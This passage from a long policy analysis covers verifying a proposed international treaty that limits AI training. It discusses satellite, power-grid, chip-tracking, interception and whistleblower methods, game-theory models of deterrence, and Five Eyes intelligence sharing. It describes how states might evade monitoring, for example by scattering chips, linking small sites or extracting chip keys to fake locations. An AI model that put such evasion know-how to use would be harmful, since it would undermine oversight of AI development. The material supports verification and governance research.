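States would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would take two years to find the rest. The deadlines are set so that inspectors arrive just before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP started on the first day could finish, which would take nearly 12 days on 1,000 chips and 117 days on 100. However, Article V gives states only 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 chips under monitoring, which conflicts with the two-year period.

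The drafters' appendix lists eleven methods of finding chips. Interception is not one of them, although it could help with several, such as following smugglers. For the smallest clusters, the drafters rely mainly on compulsory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

MIRI's team doesn't expect inspectors to find every chip. One member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even the upper guess could be too low. But many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that inspectors could find.

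A rough calculation shows what the missing chips could do if each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the speed the drafters assume. (The earlier table of training thresholds used a speed one-third as high. The drafters assume a more compact number format, in which the chip works about twice as fast, and keep it busy half the time.)

| Hidden chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
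|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 350 megawatts | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Even 10,000 chips, the lower guess, could break the treaty's limit in little more than a day. Within 12 days they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which only about 30 models had exceeded by 2025. They would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Forethought's project would require permission, while 500,000 chips would take about 23 days.

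These times are for a single project that owns all the missing chips and can make them work together, but many owners would hold them. Half a million chips in one place would use as much electricity as a city, and the drafters think that intelligence services can probably find data centres of about 10,000 chips. A cheat would have to scatter the chips among small sites and link them over ordinary networks, which would slow training. The treaty would also ban research into methods that make it easier to train across scattered sites.

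The first row of the table, a cluster of 1,000 chips, is therefore the hardest case for the treaty. The drafters call it "unclear" whether anyone could find such a cluster, yet it could break the limit in 12 days. They believe that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are safe with the algorithms of 2025, so a single breach of that size would not be a disaster, and a cheat would have to go much further to build anything they fear. Hidden chips also wear out, and an owner would struggle to replace them if inspectors controlled the supply.

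### Objections and replies

Members might cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme, with tens of thousands of staff, until the early 1990s. Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. MIRI replies that AI depends on chips from a handful of factories, and that leaders who believed everyone's survival was at stake would accept intrusive checks and fund better ones if the first proved inadequate. But leaders might believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, which would give them a strong motive to cheat. Both governments would need to remain convinced of the danger for decades.

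States outside the treaty are a further problem. The drafters estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They would offer members supervised computing power and deny chips to everyone else. One sceptic imagines a drug cartel buying up idle chips and hiring unemployed researchers. MIRI replies that chips would not be idle, since owners could still run existing models, and that few people have the necessary skills.

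North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but later built a bomb, which it first tested 21 years after signing. That delay is a respectable result for a treaty meant to slow the spread of a weapon, but Scher and colleagues need a better result because they think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be fatal.

Some dangerous work needs very few chips. Early research suggests that developers produced about two-thirds of recent AI innovations using less computing power than 16 H100s provide. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third every year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years.

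MIRI would therefore monitor people as well as chips. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview them and place auditors in their companies. The list of approved techniques would also make it harder to test a forbidden idea on monitored chips. But this plan assumes that people do the research, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. The draft mainly restricts the training of new models and leaves owners free to run existing ones. MIRI acknowledges that if models could automate AI research, the agreement would also need controls on running them, which would be more intrusive.

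Another difficulty is that national authorities would have to find the small clusters and punish the researchers. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong shielded local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province might protect a local AI company in the same way. Permanent foreign inspectors would help, and international inspectors already work alongside Chinese regulators in the country's civil nuclear industry. Foreign inspectors would help less if the central government itself were cheating.

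Governments might also hesitate to give one agency so many responsibilities. The technical body would oversee training, chip factories, exports and research, and could redefine which research was off-limits unless a Council member objected. The drafters admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the system, but argue that a company in sole control of superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Governments would more easily accept a body that only looked for undeclared clusters, though it would miss research that needs few chips.

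### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear than an invading army was, but expects it to become clearer with time.

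In the meantime, the drafters suggest smaller steps, first a joint declaration and limited transparency, then secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments' recent agreements on incident alerts and military AI resemble the early steps. Before the November summit, Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes an investor who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the hotline. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

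Experts from the US and China have proposed safeguards that go further than what their governments have agreed, but that would not require inspectors, as MIRI's draft would. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, and wants a shared definition of human control and a military hotline.

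The proposed talks also exclude export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. MIRI's whole plan depends on chips. Washington has since tightened those controls, and TechRadar reports new limits on Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. It also reports falling Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may legally buy. Bessent attributes the fall to China's efforts to build its own chips. If those efforts succeed, foreign sales records will be less useful for estimating how many chips China has.

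The biggest political obstacle may be that US policymakers, according to Mahmood, want to extend the American lead by up to two years before seeking an agreement with China. They reason that tighter export controls would convince Beijing to accept a deal soon rather than a worse one later. Mahmood doubts this would work because past strategic arms agreements between two countries came either when they were roughly equal or when the weaker one had concluded that it could not win. He argues that no leading country has given up its overall advantage in such a deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did restrict states that were behind, but it let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Scher and colleagues would have the United States stop as well, and they list the loss of its lead among the drawbacks.

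China's government has its own reasons to talk. Mahmood notes that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency's report that Xi urged Trump in Shenzhen to help keep AI under human control, but neither statement commits China to inspections.

Waiting would also make a later treaty harder to enforce. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a two-year delay would cut the computation needed to reach a given ability to a ninth. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could then do in 13 days what would take it 117 days now. Scher and colleagues allow inspectors 100 days to find a cluster of that size, so it could finish before they found it.

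## What signals and satellites can show about AI development

To catch a breach, a government has to learn where the chips are and what they are being used for. It can usually find a large data centre from a distance, but it can rarely tell what the machines inside are running. The same chips in the same building can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions with an old one the next. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid that training but, for now, let existing models keep answering questions.

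### Buildings, heat and electricity

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. The first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on such remote methods, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Scher and colleagues borrowed their clause on national technical means from the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. Satellites suited those treaties because a missile silo has only one use, whereas a large building full of computers could belong to a bank, a film studio or an AI laboratory.

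Analysts recognise a big AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, counting the servers around the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), such a site looks unusual from above because its computers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers, while only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have even one. A site a tenth as powerful does not stand out, because it needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and hotels have.

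This fits a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the clusters that are hardest for MIRI's treaty. They acknowledge that the figure rests on one open study and that spy agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they would not rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

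Thermal images can also show when a site starts operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a new 50-megawatt data centre with all its rooftop cooling units in place. The thermal camera showed a uniformly cold roof, so the company concluded that the site was not yet running. Drones need access to a country's airspace, which a state trying to hide a site would refuse. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu says its satellites can detect when operations start, though SatVu, like SynMax, is advertising its own service.

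Outsiders without secret sources have already found some AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI, which concentrates on very large sites, had located about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from permits, company documents and imagery. The intelligence company Strider has identified 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, 106 of them in operation. A treaty agency would start from lists like these and use secret intelligence to find the sites missing from them.

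Electricity records can help find data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after dark. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has counted 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but it does not prove that the site is a data centre.

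Getting the electricity records usually requires the cooperation of the power company, and therefore of the state that regulates it, unless they are stolen. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts energy monitoring among national technical means, including the use of grid data that a state obtains by espionage. An interception agency could help collect this data without reading engineers' e-mail.

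### What the chips are doing

Even a data centre that nobody is hiding can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's directory entry *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent in computing power to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It names Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. Satellite images of a site in a closed country, without public filings to supplement them, would show even less about the work inside.

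Instruments inside a data centre can show more than those outside it. During large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, and their power use follows distinctive patterns. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could learn to recognise these patterns in traffic and power use if the operator briefly showed them the code for some sample jobs. They expect the method to be ready within two years of starting work on it, and think it might work even against a competent cheat.

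Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They accept that power draw may distinguish developing a model from running one, but find it too coarse to check compliance with a rule that bans only some kinds of training. MIRI's draft sets such a rule, since it allows small runs and approved methods. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting connection speeds between groups of chips, so that a group could still answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run. All of these checks happen on site, so the host has to agree to them.

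### Following the chips

Several authors would start with the chips and treat the search for hidden buildings as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart give four reasons. Covert data centres may be hard to find. Better methods of training across distant sites let several data centres work as one, so watching only the biggest buildings would not be enough. Many data centres have nothing to do with AI, while the chips are closer to what a treaty is meant to control. The chip supply chain is also narrow. TSMC and ASML are dominant, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

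Tracking would also shrink the search for hidden chips. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, hidden sites could contain only chips made before the treaty, so inspectors would need just one large search at the beginning. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking and on-site control would keep working as the treaty's threshold fell, and that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail. But they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it, because progress on the other parts may be easier.

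Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a very generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. However, sales records don't always include the chips' location. They also depend on sellers' cooperation, and a country that makes its own chips can keep its records secret.

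Shipping records and court cases show the scale of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median, and an indictment usually comes long after the chips have arrived.

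C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 500 chips at roughly $30,000 each, so such records are better for tracing routes than for estimating totals.

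American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in servers they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* adds that they did this only with selected shipments already under investigation. This method doesn't require the buyer's consent, but someone has to reach the goods before they leave friendly territory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that US conditions on licensed chips are hard to audit once the chips are in China, and asks whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to back up the controls.

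A chip could instead reveal its location by replying to messages from several servers at known places, which time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Combining the limits from several servers narrows the location to a region. Scher and Thiergart consider this imprecision an advantage, because an owner may be more willing to disclose a region than an address.

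Location tracking relies on the chip proving its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that present safeguards would not stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor to existing equipment would take one to three years, and that replacing the world's chips with better protected ones would take two to five years. The owner must also accept a foreign device in its machine. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) describes a dispute over foreign chips, and Beijing is likely to view a compulsory tracking function as a backdoor too.

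### Intercepted messages and cyber access

Interception doesn't require anyone's consent and can reveal plans that photographs can't, such as the date of a laboratory's next training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using it on AI developers, data centres and chip producers.

Strong encryption prevents anyone who intercepts a call or e-mail from learning its content, though records of who contacted whom often remain readable. A state project with good security will also keep its most sensitive conversations off ordinary networks. Koopmanschap and Barten give sizes at which satellites and power records stop being able to detect projects, but give none for signals intelligence, because it depends on traces that a careful project can suppress. Nobody seems to have published a measured success rate for signals intelligence against hidden AI projects.

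Agencies can get around encryption by hacking into the computers where people write and read the messages. Hacking is also the only remote method that could settle what a cluster is doing, since the records of a training run are on the developer's own machines. Such access may be easier to gain than it should be. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reviewed security at American laboratories and data centres, and TIME reported its conclusion under the headline *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. That finding concerns Chinese access to American facilities, so it doesn't show how well Western agencies can see into Chinese laboratories.

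Better data-centre security would make AI development harder to monitor from outside. Lawfare describes how spies could enter a data centre that several customers share, and recommends standards for access, staff screening and equipment. The US Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting the sale of Chinese equipment to American data centres, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Such measures guard against theft but, like the tight security of Forethought's allied project, would also keep out rivals checking for cheating on an agreement.

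Purchases can reveal a project without any intrusion. Harris and Harris expect that if China began diverting generators and transformers to its own sites, foreign customers would notice longer waits for this equipment. But a construction boom or a trade dispute would also lengthen the waits.

Even a successful intercept may become harder to trust. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and fill the world with disinformation and noise, which makes human sources more important. A body that could impose sanctions would be an obvious target for forged intercepts, since one convincing fake might lead to trade sanctions on the forger's rival.

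### People who know

Large AI projects employ many people, and any of them might disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the published paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts exclude construction crews, suppliers and maintenance staff, who might also notice something.

The more people a forbidden project employs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person independently had a one in 500 chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 6 percent with 30 people, 44 percent with 287 and 92 percent with 1,254. The one in 500 figure is invented, and colleagues in a secret project influence and watch each other, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues warn that projects could need fewer people as AI takes over engineering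 work, although people would still have to build and maintain the sites.

A government can run a hotline or pay an informant without the host state's cooperation. A full whistleblower programme needs that cooperation because it works best when inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which makes it harder for the state to silence them. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already extends the union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Those rules do not protect engineers in China.

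### Intelligence beside inspections and hardware checks

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because these methods can't reliably do any part of the verification on their own.

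They rate intelligence work as well tried and possible without consent, but also as more adversarial, harder for third parties to check, and of "unclear effectiveness". By contrast, they could sketch a fix for every weakness they found in the technical layers, but those fixes need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also find that most of their methods aren't ready, and would make up for this by giving inspectors more physical access. Intelligence would therefore matter most in a treaty's early years and wherever a state refused to let inspectors in.

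Most published plans give interception little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found satellite surveillance in six, but cyber or signals intelligence in only two.

Like MIRI's draft, Baker and colleagues' proposal would leave spying to states. They note that the nuclear inspectorate has often learned of violations from national agencies. An international agency authorised to spy would expose governments to new risks. In a treaty between the United States and China, they suggest, a third country could rely on each to catch the other's violations, since both have strong reasons to try. This is a strong argument against an agency that intercepts signals itself, but a weaker one against states sharing intelligence, which they say may help a neutral verifier. A third country that relied on the two rivals would also not learn of a breach that both preferred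 to overlook.

### Why pooling helps, and when it doesn't

The strongest argument for pooling intelligence is that even a good detection method, used alone, can produce mostly false alarms when covert training centres are rare. If the world had 2,000 large sites and 10 were covert training centres, satellite analysis that flagged 90 percent of the covert sites and 2 percent of the innocent ones would flag 9 covert sites and about 40 innocent ones. Only 18 percent of the flags would be correct.

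Now suppose an intelligence agency checks the 49 flagged sites against intercepts with the same error rates. It would again flag about 8 of the 9 covert sites and fewer than 1 of the 40 innocent ones, so about 91 percent of the remaining flags would be right. If all the suspect sites were in one country, inspecting 49 of them under MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would take more than two years, but inspecting 9 would take only months.

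The result depends heavily on how the sources are combined and whether they make the same mistakes.

| Rule for accusing a site | Covert sites flagged (of 10) | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery alone | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Both sources, with unrelated errors | 8.1 | 0.8 | 91% |
| Both sources, where intercepts repeat half of the false alarms | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |
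| Either source | 9.9 | 79 | 11% |

Agreement between sources can mislead when they depend on the same thing. Satellite images and electricity records both reflect a site's power use, so a cryptocurrency mine could set off both, and their agreement would be weak evidence of AI development. An intercepted message about a training schedule doesn't depend on power use, so it adds more. Similarly, when several agencies repeat one informant's story in separate reports, analysts would mistake one source for several. To catch this, they need to know where each report came from, which agencies like to keep from each other.

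Requiring the two sources to agree also means missing about two of the ten covert sites, while imagery alone would miss only one. A sensible agency would use either source to decide where to look and require both before it accused anyone. The reliability of the evidence also depends on how rare cheating is. If only one of the 2,000 sites were covert, a site flagged by imagery alone would have about a 2 percent chance of being covert, and a site flagged by both sources would have about a 50 percent chance. If nearly everyone obeyed a treaty, most accusations would be false unless the evidence were very good.

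All these rates are made up for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to public sources. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short proposal that its author calls very raw, is named after banks' anti-money-laundering checks. It proposes combining company registers, equipment purchases, building permits, job advertisements and water use. Much of this information could be collected without spies or consent, at least in countries that publish such records.

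### How fast detection has to be

Estimates of the chance of detecting a covert project are scarce and mostly rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the risk for its Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in the year before a deal without giving Washington clear evidence. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

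Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the question round and asks how likely detection would have to be. The economist's model has a leader and a follower who both pause development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly goes ahead gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country notices in time, it restarts its own programme, and both are back in an open race worth 1.0. Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating stops paying when

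p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5,

which gives a p of about 32 percent. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. A 32 percent chance of a finding within those 12 months corresponds to an average wait of 31 months, so monitoring could be quite slow and still deter.

If deterrence failed and a country cheated, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut its chances to 10 percent, monitors would have to produce a finding every five months on average. In Gan's example, monitoring at that level would cost more than three times what either country would be willing to pay.

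Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more of them and takes less time to overtake the paused leader.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters | Worth the cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
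| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

With these numbers, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts for a real treaty, but the trend is relevant to the proposed body. Analysts who counted chips and data centres would see the danger growing, while those who followed only the AI models would miss it, because the gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause.

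Rivals who are closer together have less time. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan also assumes that a finding is true and that the other country acts on it. In the earlier example, 18 percent of alarms from a single source were correct, so a government that restarted its programme at the first alarm would end the agreement over an innocent site about four times out of five. Waiting for a second source to confirm the alarm would use up some of the few months it had.

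## The Five Eyes: how allied agencies share signals intelligence

Pooling reduces false alarms only if agencies promptly hand over what they collect and let one another see where it came from. The Five Eyes agencies have worked this way since the 1940s. They are the American National Security Agency (NSA), which is by far the largest, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), and smaller counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2010 the NSA and GCHQ released the alliance's founding papers, which cover 1940 to 1956 and include its early rules. The current rules are still secret. The campaign group Privacy International sued for them in 2017 but obtained appendices only up to 1961, according to its *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

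### Sharing by default

Britain and the United States signed the first agreement, BRUSA (later renamed UKUSA), on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime code-breaking partnership. Each side would give the other all its "raw traffic" (unanalysed intercepted messages), along with finished reports and technical material, "continuously, currently and without request". That phrase appears in the first two sets of working rules, which NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* (2010) prints side by side. It is also in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010), a revision from 1955 and 1956 that the two agencies had agreed on but their governing boards had not yet approved.

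Under the revised text, a government could exclude intercepts from the exchange only if the other agreed. It could withhold a method or technique without the other's consent, but it had to describe what it was withholding well enough for the other to grasp its significance. Each partner therefore knew roughly what it was not receiving. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would send the technical body whatever they chose, so nobody else would learn that a government had withheld an intercept.

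Intercepts can contain business secrets, so neither side could pass them to anyone who would exploit them commercially unless the other side agreed each time. A body that monitored AI companies would need a stricter rule, because some of its members would be home to those companies' competitors.

The agencies' written rules did not commit them to a fixed division of labour, although popular accounts such as Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* describe the NSA and GCHQ splitting code-breaking by country to avoid duplicating work. The 1946 rules called for as much division of labour as possible, but two years later the agencies rejected any fixed allocation of tasks because it would stop them from moving staff to whatever their own governments wanted next. Either side could drop a task when it needed to, sometimes without notice, though it would try to keep intercepting if its material was unique.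 That suits allies with many common targets. In a treaty body with the same rules, one member might be the only one able to monitor a certain region's data centres, and if a war drew its linguists away, nobody would have a duty to replace them.

The agencies also agreed on common terminology, report layouts and procedures. Each posted a senior liaison officer to the other's country, normally with free access to the offices that produced communications intelligence, and they lent each other specialists. Under their common security rules of 1948, someone who had handled the most sensitive material was supposed to wait a year before taking work where a foreign power might be able to question them.

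### Two tiers of member

Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Filer (2019), in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*, writes that all three were recognized as "collaborating Dominions" by July 1948. The dates differ partly because the three countries' status was ambiguous. In the 1955–56 text they are neither parties to the agreement nor outsiders. Britain had to obtain formal assurances that they would follow the main rules, and they had to accept the security regulations without reservation. Neither Britain nor the United States could give them the other's intercepts without consent, and the directors of GCHQ and the NSA decided which technical material was relevant to the three countries' work. New Zealand dealt with the American agencies through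 Australia and Britain until 1980.

The closest the five countries came to a shared organisation was a centre in Melbourne. Britain proposed it in 1946 as a multinational body in which Britain, Australia and New Zealand would have equal roles. Australia welcomed the help but insisted on controlling the centre and appointing its head. New Zealand had so few trained people that a 1948 report to its prime minister suggested contributing one army officer, who was already there. In the 1955–56 papers, the centre is still a joint organisation with an integrated staff and technical direction from GCHQ, but it is under the Australian Department of Defence. It is a small precedent for the common analysis centre described earlier, but it later became the host country's national signals intelligence agency.

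### No headquarters and no treaty to enforce

*Five Eyes SIGINT governance* (2018), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, estimates that the Five Eyes agencies issue about 500 reports a day and share most of them. The agencies can also direct some of each other's collection systems. Senior officials hold teleconferences every month, and in some cases every week. The post also counts 49 conferences or other meetings involving at least two members, based on two years of an internal NSA newsletter that Edward Snowden leaked.

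The post's comparison of the five agencies to a "single, supranational entity" fits their daily work but not their powers. Each agency answers to its own government and follows its own priorities. The declassified texts create no headquarters with authority over the members, common budget or binding vote. The partners help each other with equipment case by case. Either founder can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

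Few politicians had to approve these arrangements. No Australian prime minister saw the agreement until Gough Whitlam insisted on seeing it in 1973, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). Officials could build a very close partnership partly because they didn't have to defend it in public. An AI monitoring body whose findings could cut a country off from trade would have to explain itself to parliaments from the start.

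The five also have no treaty to enforce, though allies can act together without one. After the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Britain's allies expelled 153 undeclared Russian intelligence officers. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023) gives this as proof of what partnerships can do. But each government chose whether to join in, and expelling diplomats costs much less than banning trade in chips.

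### Who may pass intelligence on

Originator control makes generous sharing tolerable. A 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, obtained by Privacy International, contains one version of it. The government receiving information promised not to release it to a third government without approval, to use it only for the purpose given, to protect it about as well as the supplier did, and to respect trade secrets.

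The limit on how material may be used would matter as much to the proposed body as the limit on who sees it. If Britain gave the United States an intercept to help protect American computer networks, Washington could not use it to accuse a Chinese laboratory of illegal AI training unless Britain agreed. Britain might well refuse in order to protect its source. Under the 1948 rules, protecting the source was "of supreme importance" in peace as well as war.

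Consent also becomes harder to get as evidence improves, because combining unrelated sources makes a finding more reliable but gives more agencies a veto over its release. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency would agree to release its material 80 percent of the time and decided independently of the others. A finding that combined two agencies' material could be released 64 percent of the time, and one that combined five agencies' material only 33 percent of the time.

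Originator control can also prevent harm by keeping information away from governments that would misuse it. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar, about whom Canada produced inaccurate intelligence that later reached the United States. American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. But governments have also treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a watchdog investigating a case like Arar's may need a foreign agency's permission to read the file. If an international body relied entirely on intelligence shared by national agencies, its watchdog would need their permission at every step.

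### When partners stop sharing

In 1985 New Zealand's Labour government banned visits by nuclear ships, and the United States retaliated by cutting back military cooperation. The Los Angeles Times article *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties* reported that the cuts extended to the sharing of raw military intelligence. Some officials in Washington wanted to end all intelligence ties. Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director, argued strongly against damaging the five-nation arrangement, and New Zealand stayed in. But according to Filer's sources, the NSA asked the other members to remove American material from what they sent to Wellington.

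Neither the United States nor New Zealand cut the other off completely. New Zealand kept intercepting signals and sharing intelligence. According to *New military bans ‘not expected’*, Prime Minister David Lange said in 1986 that Washington still passed on intelligence directly relevant to New Zealand's strategic position. New Zealand's signals agency judged that its own stations could not make up for a complete loss of American help. The government gave the agency more money and staff, and a second interception station opened in the Waihopai valley in 1989.

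New Zealand's signals intelligence agency targeted French communications, but it seems to have had no warning when French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985. One of its stations intercepted 165,174 messages in the 1985–86 reporting year. After the bombing, New Zealand asked the NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephones in Paris. The case is a reason not to expect too much from interception, since a well-run secret operation can leave no trace even in a very large collection of messages.

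More recently, in March 2025, the Trump administration used intelligence as leverage by pausing sharing with Ukraine, which is not a Five Eyes member. In *When “Four Eyes” is Not an Insult*, Knight lists the pause, American talk of annexing Canada, and officials' blunders on the messaging app Signal among the reasons the other members have discussed a "Four Eyes" alliance without the United States. She expects such an alliance to struggle to match American resources and reach.

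The British parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion from older cases. It warned that even partners who share Britain's values may change their approach unexpectedly, and noted that British agencies had been slow to notice when the United States changed its treatment of detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain therefore keeps some ability to collect intelligence alone. Smaller members of an AI monitoring body would need the same ability, at least for satellite images and trade records, or one government could cut off their access to this information by withdrawing.

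### What the allies already share about AI

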